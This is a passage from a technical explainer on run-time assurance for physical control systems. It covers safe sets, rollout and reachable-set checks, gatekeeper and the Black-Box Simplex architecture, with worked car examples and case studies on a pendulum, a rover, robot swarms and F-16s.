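The Sant'Anna design places the neural network in an untrusted domain and all safety-critical functions in a trusted one. For the pendulum, the untrusted domain had three processor cores running Linux, and the trusted domain had one core running a small real-time operating system. CLARE gave Linux no access to the sensors or the motor. The routine that first swings the rod upright also ran in the trusted domain, so the network had no direct control at start-up either. Accelerat makes CLARE, and three of the researchers hold shares in the company.

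The pendulum's state x consists of the angles of the rod and the arm and the speeds at which they are changing. The researchers calculated an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in these four dimensions, to fit inside the region from which the baseline controller can bring the rod back to balance. A state is inside the ellipsoid if

xᵀPx < 1,

where P is a four-by-four matrix calculated in advance. The value is zero when the pendulum is balanced and at rest, and reaches 1 at the edge. At that point the safety monitor switches to the baseline controller, and it returns control to the network only once the value falls below 0.1. With a single threshold, control could flip rapidly between the two.

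The researchers tested the ellipsoid by simulating starts from points on its boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5%. The baseline controller recovered from every point they sampled, though they accept that sampling cannot prove it would recover from all of them. In a demonstration on the real pendulum, a strong push sent the rod towards instability while the network was in control. The monitor switched to the baseline controller, which steadied the rod, and the network then resumed control.

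This design closes off the physical bypasses, but it does not check every command. The monitor tests only the current state, so a bad command issued near the edge of the ellipsoid could carry the pendulum beyond recovery before the next test. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee would require predicting the next state. They left prediction out because time and computing resources were limited and the ellipsoid was conservative. They report that the problem never occurred in their experiments. Their measurements suggest that there was time for a simple prediction in most cycles, since the trusted steps took so little of each one.

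The second plant was a small rover that drove along a corridor about 20 metres long with two turns. A laser scanner measured up to 300,000 points ten times a second, and the trusted software reduced them to three distances, one straight ahead and one 45 degrees to each side. The network used these distances to propose a speed and a turning rate. A camera sent data only to the untrusted domain, because the researchers considered its distance estimates less reliable than the laser's.

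The rover's baseline controller is a speed limiter. As obstacles come closer, it caps the speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1 metre per second, and then stops the rover until a human operator lets it continue. The researchers set these limits by experiment because the wheels slid on the corridor floor. To test the obstacle distances used for forward driving, they commanded the rover towards an obstacle at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second, and it stopped without a collision. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the trusted software triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle.

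The researchers simulated an attack through the untrusted domain's internet connection by doubling the network's speed commands, which raised their maximum from 1 to 2 metres per second. The rover weaved along the straight, and the limiter slowed it there and in both turns, but it reached the end without an emergency stop. Communication between the domains added little delay, as more than 99% of round trips took 10 microseconds or less. The rover's trusted software met its deadline in all 3,000 measured cycles.

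The attack tested the speed limiter much more than the isolation. Nobody tried to break out of Linux into the trusted domain or to slow the trusted software by overloading shared hardware. Nesti and colleagues concede that the attack may not count as a proper cyberattack.

The side distances have a more serious weakness. The researchers kept them short because the corridor was only about two metres wide and longer ones would have caused many unnecessary stops. They justified this by noting that the network never commands more than 1 metre per second. The safety argument therefore depends on the untrusted network staying within that speed. It does not cover the simulated attack, where the speed was 2 metres per second, even though the rover completed the run. The trusted software could have imposed the limit of 1 metre per second itself, which would not have affected a network that never exceeds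 it.

The rover's trusted domain is also large. It runs a reduced Linux and ROS 2, a widely used robotics framework that sometimes behaved unexpectedly, according to Nesti and colleagues. Anderson considered operating systems of 100,000 instructions practically impossible to validate, and even a reduced Linux is far larger. The pendulum's single core and small real-time operating system come much closer to being verifiable.

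## Checking whether a command leaves a way back to safety

Unlike the monitor on the Sant'Anna pendulum, a decision module that checks every command has to predict the state each command would put the plant in, then confirm that the baseline controller could keep the plant safe from there. The module can check whether the predicted state lies in a region that engineers calculated in advance, or it can simulate the baseline controller at run time.

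### Safe sets and forward invariance

A car driving straight at a wall is simple enough to work through with exact numbers. Let x be the car's position in metres, with the wall at x = 0 and the car at negative x, and let v be its speed towards the wall in metres per second. The command u is an acceleration between −1 (full braking) and 1 (full throttle) metres per second squared. In this simplified model, full braking keeps acting after the car stops, so the car backs away from the wall. Hobbs and colleagues use the same equations for a spacecraft approaching an object.

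The only safety rule is that the car must not go past the wall, so the constraint set C contains every state with x ≤ 0. Full braking from speed v takes v seconds and covers v²/2 metres. The car can therefore stop in time if v²/2 ≤ −x, which is the same as h ≥ 0, where

h(x, v) = −2x − v² for v > 0.

For a car that is standing still or backing away from the wall, h = −x. While the car is moving towards the wall, h is twice the distance that an emergency stop would leave between the car and the wall.

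The states with h ≥ 0 form a safe set S. A car that starts in S and brakes fully never leaves S, so control engineers call S forward invariant under full braking. In general, a set is forward invariant under a control law if a plant that starts in the set and follows the law never leaves it. A safe set is a forward invariant set that lies inside the constraint set. The constraint set is seldom forward invariant under any law, because it includes states from which no command can prevent a crash.

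The safe set depends on the control law as well as on the plant. If the baseline controller brakes at only half strength, stopping takes v² metres, so a car two metres from the wall is safe only up to 1.41 metres per second, compared with 2 under full braking. The viability kernel is the largest safe set that any permitted control law can achieve. In the wall example, S is the viability kernel, because no command stops the car sooner than full braking. For most plants, engineers know only a smaller safe set, and a module that uses it will refuse some commands from which the plant could recover.

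### The region check

Given a safe set S, the decision module can run the following check at every step:

1. Measure the plant's state.
2. Predict the state that would follow from the proposed command.
3. If the predicted state lies in S, send the proposed command to the plant.
4. Otherwise, send the baseline controller's command.

With steps of 0.1 seconds and a constant acceleration during each step, the car's next state is

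x′ = x + 0.1v + 0.005u and v′ = v + 0.1u.

Suppose the car is at x = −2. The table shows what happens for two speeds and several commands.

| Speed now | Command u | Next position | Next speed | Next h | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 (full throttle) | −1.845 | 1.6 | 1.13 | Accept |
| 1.9 | 1 (full throttle) | −1.805 | 2.0 | −0.39 | Refuse |
| 1.9 | 0 (coasting) | −1.810 | 1.9 | 0.01 | Accept |
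| 1.9 | −1 (full braking) | −1.815 | 1.8 | 0.39 | Baseline's command |

At 1.5 metres per second, the car can take one step of full throttle and still stop with 57 centimetres to spare. At 1.9 metres per second, the same step would leave too little room to stop, so the module rejects the command and brakes. Full braking keeps h at 0.39, its value before the step, because h already accounts for the distance the car covers while braking. Coasting would also have passed the check, by a small margin.

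Testing only the current state reduces performance here. One step of full throttle lowers h by 0.4v + 0.02, which is 0.78 at a speed of 1.9. A module that does not check the proposed command has to allow for the worst one, so at that speed it must hand over to the baseline controller as soon as h falls below 0.78. At x = −2 and the same speed, h is 0.39, so the baseline controller would already be braking, although coasting is safe for another step.

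The region check works for any advanced controller, and the proof is a short induction. In the proof, z is the plant's state, F(z, u) is the state one step later under command u, and b(z) is the baseline controller's command. Since S is forward invariant under the baseline controller, F(z, b(z)) is in S whenever z is in S.

Suppose the plant's current state z is in S. The module accepts the proposed command u only if the next state, F(z, u), is also in S. If it refuses u, the next state is F(z, b(z)), which is in S too. A plant that starts in S therefore stays in S, and it never breaks a rule because S lies inside C. The argument places no condition on u, so it holds for any kind of controller.

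The proof assumes that the plant starts in S, that the module knows the state and that F predicts the next one correctly. It also covers only the moments when one step ends and the next begins. For example, a car 1.25 millimetres from the wall and moving at 5 centimetres per second has h = 0. If it brakes at 0.9 instead of 1, it goes 0.14 millimetres past the wall in the middle of the step, backs away, and ends the step 0.75 millimetres clear. A module that tested only the end state would accept this command. The module therefore has to check the path within each step as well, or keep a margin large enough to cover it.

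### Finding a safe region

In the wall example, the textbook formula for stopping distance gives the safe set. Most plants have no such formula, so engineers have to propose a region and then prove that the baseline controller keeps the plant inside it.

A common tool for this is a Lyapunov function V, which behaves like the energy of a system with friction. V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it decreases while the baseline controller runs the plant. If the plant starts with V ≤ 1, V stays at or below 1 under that controller. The region where V ≤ 1 is therefore a safe set if it lies inside the constraint set.

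Hobbs and colleagues give an example that works for the same car in a different task. The car must now stay within a metre of a mark on the road and below 1 metre per second in either direction. With x as the distance from the mark, the baseline controller applies u = −x − v, which acts like a spring and a damper. Their Lyapunov function is

V = 1.2x² + 0.2xv + 1.1v².

Under this control law, V changes at a rate of −0.2x² − 2v², so it falls unless the car is at rest on the mark. The region V ≤ 1 is an ellipse that fits inside the limits on position and speed.

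This calculation assumes that the car can deliver whatever acceleration the formula gives. In parts of the ellipse, the formula requires as much as 1.27 metres per second squared, which is more than the car's limit of 1. To keep the required acceleration within that limit, the engineer has to shrink the region to V ≤ 0.62, which has 62% of the original area. The car might well recover from the rest of the original ellipse with its acceleration capped at 1, but the calculation no longer proves that it would.

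A barrier certificate has to meet a weaker condition than a Lyapunov function, because the plant does not have to settle at a target. The engineer looks for a function that is positive inside the region and zero on its edge, and shows that the baseline controller never lets it fall while the plant is on the edge. The function h for the wall qualifies because, while the car is moving towards the wall, h changes at the rate −2v(1 + u), which is zero under full braking and negative under every other command.

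Finding either kind of function is usually difficult. If polynomials describe the plant's motion, an optimisation method called sum-of-squares programming can search for one automatically, but Hobbs and colleagues rate the computation it needs as moderate to high. For linear plants, an easier method uses linear matrix inequalities, a well-understood type of optimisation problem, to produce a control law and an ellipsoid in which that law keeps the plant safe. Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Model Predictive Real-Time Monitoring of Linear Systems*, trace this method's use in Simplex back to Seto's early work. The Sant'Anna monitor also uses an ellipsoid.

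Ellipsoids fit badly into regions with corners, and they waste more of the region as the number of state variables grows. A circle fills 79% of the square around it, while a ball fills 31% of the cube around it in four dimensions and only 0.25% in ten.

Simulating the baseline controller from every point on a fine grid, and recording where it succeeds, is impractical for a plant with many state variables. Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2014), in *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability*, calculated how long this would take with 11 state variables. With 100 values for each variable there are 10²² starting points, and at a microsecond each the simulations would take 317 million years. A year of computing would allow about 17 values per variable, which puts neighbouring grid points for an angle about 20 degrees apart. The real state will nearly always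 lie between grid points, so even a completed grid would not prove where the controller succeeds.

### Simulating the fallback from one state

A decision module does not need a map of the whole safe set. At each step it has to check only the state that the proposed command leads to, and simulating from a single state is computationally feasible. In a rollout check, the module predicts that state and simulates the baseline controller from there for a fixed time T. It accepts the command if the simulated plant satisfies every rule along the way and ends inside a small region that engineers have already proved safe, which Hobbs and colleagues call the backup set.

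For the car, the backup set can be every stationary position short of the wall, and the baseline controller can brake to a halt and then hold the car still. At x = −2 and v = 1.5, one step of full throttle leads to x = −1.845 and v = 1.6. The simulated car then brakes for 1.6 seconds, covers 1.28 metres and stops at x = −0.565, so the module accepts the command. From the same position at v = 1.9, the same command leads to x = −1.805 and v = 2. The car would then need two metres to stop and would end up about 20 centimetres past the wall, so the module rejects the command.

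These are the same decisions as in the region check, because h comes from solving the rollout analytically. For most plants nobody can solve it that way, so the module has to run the simulation.

The backup set lets a simulation of limited length support a claim about all future time. Suppose the module simulated only one second of braking and checked only for collisions. From x = −1.805 and v = 2, the car would reach x = −0.305 after that second, moving at 1 metre per second. It would not have hit anything, so the module would approve a command that makes a crash certain. Requiring the simulation to end in the backup set prevents this, because the car has not stopped. The requirement also makes the module reject safe commands if the simulation is too short. With T = 1.5 seconds, for example, the car from the accepted case would still be moving at 0.1 metres per second, so the module would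 reject a safe command.

The induction argument still works with little change. The module accepts a command only after verifying that the baseline controller can bring the plant from the next state into the backup set. If the module rejects the following command, the baseline controller takes over and carries out the verified manoeuvre.

Engineers can often pick a backup set from what they know of the machine. Cars and hovering drones can stop. A fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop, can circle in clear air. A spacecraft near another can enter an elliptical path, twice as long as it is wide, that takes it around the other indefinitely with its thrusters off. Hobbs and colleagues warn that many such sets have no thickness, so the slightest disturbance pushes the plant out of them. The designer then needs a control law that brings the plant back, or a larger safe region around the set.

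A larger backup set allows shorter rollouts because the simulated plant reaches it sooner, and shorter simulations tend to have smaller prediction errors. Rollouts handle changing surroundings better than a safe set calculated in advance. If an obstacle appears, the module only has to add it to the simulation, whereas the safe set may need recalculating. In practice, designers combine the two methods by calculating as large a region as they can beforehand and using simulation to extend it.

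### From one predicted path to all possible ones

A rollout follows a single path, but with slight sensor errors or wind, the plant could be in any of many states. The module can allow for this by calculating the reachable set, which contains every state the plant could be in at a given time under stated limits on the uncertainty. It accepts a command only if the whole set stays within the rules throughout and ends inside the backup set.

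Suppose the car's measured position could be wrong by 5 centimetres and its measured speed by 0.1 metres per second, while a slope or the wind could add or subtract 0.1 metres per second squared. The measured state is x = −2 and v = 1.7, and the advanced controller proposes full throttle. In a single rollout, the car stops 20 centimetres short of the wall. With the uncertainty included, its position after the step could be anywhere from x = −1.886 to x = −1.764, and its speed from 1.69 to 1.91. In the worst case, with the brakes delivering only 0.9, it would stop 26 centimetres past the wall, so the module refuses a command that the single rollout would have approved. At a measured speed of 1.5, the module would still accept full throttle, but the worst-case gap would be 16 centimetres, compared with 57 in the single rollout.

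Reachable sets for more complicated plants have awkward shapes that take a lot of memory to store. Bak and colleagues cite a biological model with nine variables for which an established tool produced about 300 kilobytes of output per time step. Designers of earlier Simplex systems calculated reachable sets in advance, so they had to store the results on a small computer and search them at run time.

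Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design*, moved the calculation into the control loop. They kept the ellipsoid from the linear matrix inequalities but let the advanced controller take the plant outside it, provided that under the baseline controller the plant would obey the rules in every state it could reach and would return to the ellipsoid. This is a rollout check that uses a reachable set instead of a single path, with the ellipsoid as the backup set.

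Their algorithm surrounds the possible states with a box. The engineer supplies a function that limits how fast each variable can change inside any given box. The algorithm uses these limits to move each face of the box far enough that no possible state can escape, then advances the time by one step and repeats. Each new box also includes some states that the plant cannot reach, and this excess builds up over a long prediction. The algorithm avoids much of this excess because it only has to predict until the plant returns to the ellipsoid. After each complete pass, it halves the step size and starts again to get a tighter result, until the deadline.

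The researchers tested the method on a four-variable model of an inverted pendulum whose motor had limited force. The advanced controller could operate in a region 227% larger than with the ellipsoid alone, and the best possible improvement, estimated by simulation, was 247%. "227% larger" literally means 3.27 times the size, but *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016), the journal version by the same four researchers, says only "over twice as large", which would also fit 2.27 times. On either reading, the method covered more than nine-tenths of the region from which the pendulum recovered in simulation. This recovery region is an estimate from sampled points, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Formal Modeling, Monitoring, and Control of Emergence in Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) labels it unverified.

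The ellipsoid was a fairly weak baseline because it excludes states from which the motor would reach its limit, cuts off corners of the recoverable region, and needs a buffer for the worst command the advanced controller could issue in one step. The result is still useful because many Simplex designs rely on such an ellipsoid. The method also runs on modest hardware, including ARM processors and AVR microcontrollers, which are small, cheap chips.

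All these checks depend on one baseline controller, so they reject a command if that controller cannot recover, even if another could. Chen and Sankaranarayanan removed this dependence for linear plants. Their monitor determines whether some sequence of permitted commands would keep the plant safe for a set number of steps under all disturbances within their limits. It calculates most of the reachable set in advance as a formula in which the future commands are unknowns. At run time, it fills in the measured state and solves for commands that satisfy the safety rule.

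This nearly tests whether a command is recoverable in the full sense, but the monitor checks only a limited time ahead. With a one-second horizon, it would pass the car at x = −1.805 and v = 2, which can avoid the wall for a second by braking but will certainly hit it later. A decision module would also need a controller that can carry out the commands the monitor finds. Chen and Sankaranarayanan present their monitor as a complement to the Simplex checks and suggest using it to steer the plant back to where a verified controller can take over.

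### When the fallback manoeuvre is a poor guide

Judging a command by what the baseline controller could do next can make a module reject safe commands. For example, suppose a car approaching a railway crossing must not stop on the tracks, and its baseline controller can only brake to a halt. At some point, if the car moves one more step forward, braking will leave it on the tracks. A rollout check rejects that step, so the car stops in front of the crossing. If no train was coming, the car could have safely driven across and braked on the far side. The check does not cover this option because it tests only what happens if the baseline controller takes over after a single step.

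Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) call this problem "safety evaluation on backup" in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* and compare three methods that it affects to different degrees. Model predictive shielding is the rollout check with one step of the advanced controller followed by the baseline controller. Backup CBF also relies on the predicted fallback manoeuvre, but it adjusts an unsafe command instead of refusing it. Gatekeeper simulates the advanced controller for longer before the baseline controller takes over.

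At each update, gatekeeper tries a range of switching times up to a limit. For each one, it simulates the advanced controller until the switch and the baseline controller afterward, and tests whether the whole path obeys the rules and ends in the backup set. It selects the latest switching time that passes. The car at the railway crossing could proceed, because switching a few seconds later, on the far side, would pass the test. Gatekeeper also accepts every command that model predictive shielding accepts, since switching after one step is among the options it tries.

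Kim and colleagues simulated much the same trap. A robot has to travel along a narrow hallway to a goal, while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through at 3 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed. The only refuge is a pocket in the side wall, and the baseline controller drives the robot there. Under either model predictive shielding or Backup CBF, the robot retreated to the pocket each time the obstacle approached and never reached the goal. Under gatekeeper, it waited in the pocket during the first pass, then left and reached the goal.

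Their other scenario was a five-lane motorway. The car's own lane was clear, so it had no need to leave it. Another vehicle was moving in the next lane, and the baseline controller's manoeuvre was to change to an empty lane on the far side of that vehicle. A module that allows for only one more step has to make this lane change while the way across is still open, or it loses its verified escape. Model predictive shielding and Backup CBF both changed lanes, while gatekeeper kept the car in its lane.

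| Scenario | Method | Steps with the command left unchanged | Reached the goal | Average computing time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | Backup CBF | 28.8% | No | 10.33 |
| Hallway | Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.31 |
| Hallway | gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 10.86 |
| Motorway | Backup CBF | 60.8% | Yes | 27.90 |
| Motorway | Model predictive shielding | 67.5% | Yes | 2.64 |
| Motorway | gatekeeper | 100% | Yes | 3.63 |

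Running the simulations for different switching times in parallel cut the search's average time to 1.30 milliseconds in the hallway and 2.97 milliseconds on the motorway, about the same as for model predictive shielding. Updates came every 100 milliseconds in the hallway and every 50 on the motorway, so on average all three methods finished well before the next update.

The figures are averages over five simulated trials per scenario, and the scenarios suit gatekeeper, which one of the four researchers helped to develop. In a plant like the car at the wall, the chance of stopping only gets worse as the car goes on, so switching later would gain nothing. Gatekeeper also has to predict further ahead. In the hallway, it tried up to 10 seconds of the advanced controller followed by 12 seconds of the baseline controller, so the simulation had to predict the obstacle's position correctly up to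 22 seconds ahead. Kim and colleagues add that if the search is too short or tries too few switching times, gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding. A poor baseline controller limits all three methods.

The longer simulation is a more serious problem when the controller is untrusted. Model predictive shielding, with the command held constant for one step, needs only the command the controller has just proposed. Gatekeeper, as Kim and colleagues describe it, also requires knowing what the controller will do for several more seconds. They treat the controller as a fixed function that the module can run on simulated states, and they allow the module to skip the full search at some updates while an earlier result is still valid. A controller with memory or randomness may behave differently from the simulation. A hostile one could drive smoothly over the crossing in every simulation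 and then stop on the tracks in reality.

The module can keep the benefit of the later switch without relying on the prediction if it stores the simulated commands. The verified plan is then a fixed list of commands followed by the baseline controller. At every step, the module accepts a new command from the controller only if it can verify a new plan that begins with that command. Otherwise, it carries out the next command on the stored list. If the controller stopped following its own prediction on the crossing, the module would take over and use the stored commands to drive the car to the far side. A wrong prediction can therefore cause the controller to lose control of the plant, but it cannot make the plant unsafe as long as the plant model holds. Unlike the baseline controller, a stored list does not react to disturbances, so the module has to verify it against the full reachable set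 and leave wider margins for longer lists.

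## Working with a fallback that is also untrusted

If a decision module stores verified commands, the controller that produced them no longer has to be trustworthy. The checks described so far, by contrast, rely on a baseline controller that engineers have at least partly verified in advance. Engineers have no direct method of producing such a controller for nonlinear plants, and many of the most capable candidates, such as model-predictive control and neural networks, are as hard to verify as the advanced controller.

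Mehmood, Sheikhi, Bak, Smolka and Stoller, at Stony Brook University, removed the need for a verified baseline controller in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical machines.) In their design, the baseline controller proposes one plan at every step, and the decision module checks it. A baseline controller that often fails can still be useful, because the module keeps only its good plans. Hobbs and colleagues treat such designs as a separate school of thought within run-time assurance.

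### One cycle with a stored plan

At the start of each step, the plant is in state z and the module holds a sequence of commands s that it has already verified. The cycle then runs as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes a single command, a = ac(z).
2. The baseline controller extends it into a full sequence t, whose first command is a.
3. The module applies its update function, update(z, s, t), which returns t if t passes the safety check and s if it does not.
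4. The module applies its step function to the result. This sends the first command to the plant and stores the rest. If only one command is left, the function sends it and also keeps it for the next cycle.
5. The plant moves to its next state, F(z, u, w), where u is the command sent and w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind.

To pass the check, a sequence must be permanently safe, meaning that the plant obeys every rule while it carries out the sequence and then repeats the last command forever, under any disturbance within the stated limits. The module checks this with a rollout or, if there is uncertainty, a reachable set.

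Model-predictive control already produces a sequence of commands. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, a short 2021 workshop paper by Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, explains how to get a sequence from a controller that returns one command at a time. The controller computes a command, simulates the plant for one step, computes the next command from the simulated state, and so on. Mehmood and colleagues keep the two controllers separate, although they trust neither, because a controller that does not have to pursue the mission can be simpler.

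The car approaching a wall shows how the cycle works. Suppose each step now lasts one second. The car starts 4 metres from the wall, moving towards it at 1 metre per second, and the stored sequence is (−1, 0), which means braking for one second and then standing still.

| Step | Position | Speed | Proposed sequence | Result | Command sent | Stored for next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 1 | 1, −1, −1, 0 | Accept | 1 | −1, −1, 0 |
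| 2 | −2.5 | 2 | 1, −1, −1, −1, 0 | Refuse | −1 | −1, 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −0.8, 0 | Refuse | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0 | −1, 1, 0 | Accept | −1 | 1, 0 |

In step 1, the proposed sequence would stop the car half a metre from the wall, so the module accepts it. In step 2, the advanced controller is at fault, because another second of full throttle would bring the car to the wall at 3 metres per second, and no plan could prevent a collision.

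In step 3, the baseline controller is at fault. The advanced controller's command, −0.8, is recoverable, since following it with −0.2 would stop the car 30 centimetres from the wall. But the baseline controller follows it with 0, which would leave the car rolling at 0.2 metres per second. The car would not reach the wall during the two listed commands, but repeating the last one would eventually make it hit the wall. The module therefore rejects the plan and brakes. In step 4, the advanced controller proposes backing away, the baseline controller completes the plan properly, and the advanced controller regains control.

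### The safety theorem

The Stony Brook researchers call a decision module correct if it accepts only permanently safe sequences. Their safety theorem holds that if the module is correct and starts with a sequence s₀ that is permanently safe from the initial state z₀, the plant never breaks a rule, whatever the two controllers return.

The proof shows by induction that, at the start of every step, the stored sequence is permanently safe from the current state. This is true at the first step by assumption. Suppose it is true at some later step, with state z and stored sequence s. The update function either keeps s or replaces it with a sequence that the module has just found permanently safe from z, so the result is permanently safe from z. The module then sends the first command. Whatever disturbance follows, the remaining commands must be permanently safe from the new state, because otherwise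 the full sequence could have led to a broken rule. If only one command was left, the definition already covers repeating it. So the claim holds at the next step too, and the plant is never in a state that breaks a rule.

The theorem fails without the command sequence s₀, because the module would have nothing safe to send if it refused the first proposal. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS* (Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, 2024 journal version) argues that s₀ should be much easier to supply than a verified baseline controller. It has to work from one known state, whereas a baseline controller has to work from every state the advanced controller may reach. For a parked car, s₀ can be a single command to stay put.

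*Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) requires the same starting condition. Its version of gatekeeper also keeps the last verified plan when no new one passes, but each plan ends by handing over to a known backup controller. This controller must also be verified, but unlike a stored list, it can react to disturbances.

The difference matters most at the end of the list. Suppose the car has stopped half a metre from the wall and the last stored command is an acceleration of 0. If the road slopes slightly towards the wall, adding an acceleration of 0.01 metres per second squared, the car reaches the wall in ten seconds. The plan is permanently safe only if its last command is something like "apply the parking brake", which relies on a trusted device to hold the car still. The Stony Brook researchers likewise assume that, on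 physical robots, a trusted low-level controller would turn each acceleration command into signals for the motors. That controller is therefore part of the trusted computing base, along with the decision module and the plant model.

The stored sequence also protects the plant when a check overruns its deadline. Evidence from a different design suggests that this is an advantage. In *SOTER* (2018), Desai, Ghosh and colleagues simulated 104 hours of drone flight with ordinary verified fallback controllers. The fallbacks averted a potential failure 109 times, but the drone crashed 34 times. In every crash, the decision module had switched to the fallback, but the computer did not run the fallback controller soon enough. A module with a stored plan only has to read the next command from memory, although the module itself must still run on time. Sheikhi and colleagues say their design does not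 suit systems where the check often times out, because the plant would spend too much time on old plans.

### When the advanced controller keeps control

A module that refuses every proposal is correct, and the safety theorem applies to it. It is also useless, because the parked car would never move. The researchers therefore prove a second theorem, about transparency. The plant executes the advanced controller's command at every step if three conditions hold:

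- The advanced controller's command is recoverable in every state the plant encounters.
- The baseline controller is optimal, meaning that it finds a permanently safe sequence beginning with that command whenever one exists.
- The decision module is optimal, meaning that it accepts every permanently safe sequence and no others.

The proof starts with a recoverable command from the advanced controller, so at least one permanently safe sequence begins with that command. The baseline controller finds this sequence or another permanently safe one that begins with the same command, and the module accepts it. The step function then sends the first command in the accepted sequence, which is the advanced controller's command.

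When there are disturbances, the first step of this proof requires "recoverable command" to mean that one fixed sequence works after every possible disturbance. The definition could also be read more weakly, to mean only that some suitable sequence exists after each disturbance. For example, a driver might be able to correct for any gust after feeling it, even if no list of corrections written beforehand would work for all gusts. Without disturbances, the two meanings are the same.

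The safety theorem depends on the module accepting no bad plans, while the transparency theorem also requires the baseline controller to find every good one. In step 3 of the car example, control was taken from the advanced controller because the baseline controller made a mistake. An untrusted fallback can therefore reduce performance even when the advanced controller does nothing wrong.

### Robots crossing a circle

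In the first case study, simulated robots start at rest, evenly spaced around a circle of radius 10, and must reach the opposite side while staying more than 1.7 units apart. Each robot has a top speed of 2 units per second and receives a new acceleration command every 0.3 seconds.

Both controllers use model-predictive control to plan ten steps ahead for all the robots together. The advanced controller balances moving the robots closer to the targets against keeping them apart. The baseline controller tries only to keep them apart and steer them out of the circle. Neither is certain to find the best solution, and the researchers made both less reliable by cutting their calculations short. Each plan consists of the advanced controller's command, ten commands from the baseline controller and a final acceleration of zero, which the module can repeat forever.

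With seven robots, the baseline controller produced an unsafe plan at step 11 that would have left two robots on courses that crossed. The module rejected the plan and used the one it had stored at the previous step, and the robots stayed clear of one another. To show that the stored plan was enough by itself, the researchers did not return control to the advanced controller in this run.

In one successful run with twelve robots, the module could return control to the main controller after switching to the stored plan. It refused ten proposals, every robot reached its target, and no two came closer than 1.724 units. But when Sheikhi and colleagues repeated the task, an average of only 8% of robots in groups of twelve reached their targets within 200 steps, and none did in groups of 13 or more. The module often sent all the robots outward on the stored plan, returned control for a few steps,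 then refused again. The 2024 version reduces this problem with command blending, which lets some robots follow the new plan while others follow the stored one.

The module's test for safety beyond the end of a plan can accept unsafe plans. It draws a line from each robot in its direction of travel and accepts the plan if no two lines cross. Two robots driving towards each other on parallel lines one unit apart would pass this test, even though they would come closer than the limit of 1.7 units. A module with this test is therefore not correct in the theorem's sense. The baseline controller makes such a case less likely by steering robots outward, but the design is meant to avoid relying on that controller.

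A slightly longer calculation fixes this. Let p be the position of one robot relative to another at the end of the plan, and v its relative velocity. If p · v ≥ 0, the robots are not getting closer and never will. Otherwise, their smallest future distance d satisfies

d² = |p|² − (p · v)²/|v|²,

and the module should require d to be more than 1.7. This test would also accept robots whose paths cross at different times, which the original one refuses.

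The researchers also measured how long it takes to calculate reachable sets for seven robots with 28 state variables in total. On a laptop, it took about 1.5 milliseconds with errors of up to 0.1 in each robot's measured position and velocity, and about 2 milliseconds with small disturbances at every step instead. Both times are under 1% of the 300 milliseconds between commands, so the calculation is fast enough. But the two controllers ignored the uncertainty when they planned. The researchers also reported only the timing and the sets for one situation, not how often the module would refuse plans over a whole run. The crossing-lines test assumes that the disturbances stop when the plan ends. If they continued, they could gradually turn two robots back towards each other.

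### F-16s with unreliable collision avoidance

The second case study used a detailed F-16 simulation that has 16 state variables per aircraft and models the delay while the engine changes thrust. The aircraft start on a large circle, facing its centre, at a speed of 807 feet per second and an altitude of 1,000 feet. The advanced controller is an autopilot that flies each aircraft straight across the circle, so without intervention they would collide in the middle.

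The baseline controller uses the ACAS Xu networks, which come from an early prototype and compress a lookup table of hundreds of gigabytes. Their designers tested them mainly with two aircraft, so here each aircraft runs a copy of the system against every other aircraft and follows the closest advisory. The networks also model turns as starting immediately, but an F-16 has to roll first.

These networks are unsafe even in the situation they were built for. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, searched backward from collisions between two aircraft, assuming perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies in a straight line. They usually found a failure in less than a minute. In one case, the networks turned the aircraft back when it was already moving clear of the intruder's path. Such failures are rare in random testing, occurring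 in about 17 of every 1.5 million simulated level encounters.

To create a plan, the baseline controller simulates the aircraft and the networks together until it reaches an ending that the module would accept. The module requires every aircraft to stay within the limits of the flight model and at least 1,500 feet from the others, three times the distance that defines a near mid-air collision. For the last several seconds of the plan, every aircraft must be banked by less than 15 degrees and every pair must be moving apart. If the aircraft then fly straight and level at constant speed, they keep moving apart, because the squared distance between two such aircraft is a quadratic function of time that keeps rising once it starts to rise.

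A new plan has to be ready every two seconds. In the starting sequence, all the aircraft fly in clockwise circles. This sequence is easy to verify because the arrangement is symmetrical. Fifteen aircraft are on a circle 90,000 feet across, and each turns at 3 degrees per second. A simple calculation that ignores the initial roll shows that neighbours never come closer than about 13,400 feet.

| Aircraft | Diameter of starting circle (ft) | Closest distance with networks alone (ft) | Closest distance with decision module (ft) |
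|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90,000 | 175 | 1,602 |
| 4 | 70,000 | 5,342 | 1,600 |
| 15 | 90,000 | Collision | 1,500.5 |

With three aircraft, the networks alone allowed a near mid-air collision, and the module prevented it. With four, both systems were safe, but the networks sent the aircraft on long detours. The module let them fly much closer to their intended straight lines because it overrode the autopilot only when it had no safe plan that began with the autopilot's command. With fifteen aircraft and 240 state variables, the module kept every pair apart, and the aircraft flew in an unprogrammed pattern resembling a roundabout.

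The safety distance is also easy to change. In a test with seven aircraft, two came within 277 feet of each other under the networks alone. The module prevented collisions with the safety distance set at 1,500, 1,000 or 500 feet, and the aircraft flew closer together at the shorter distances. Making the same change in the networks would have required recalculating the lookup table and retraining the networks.

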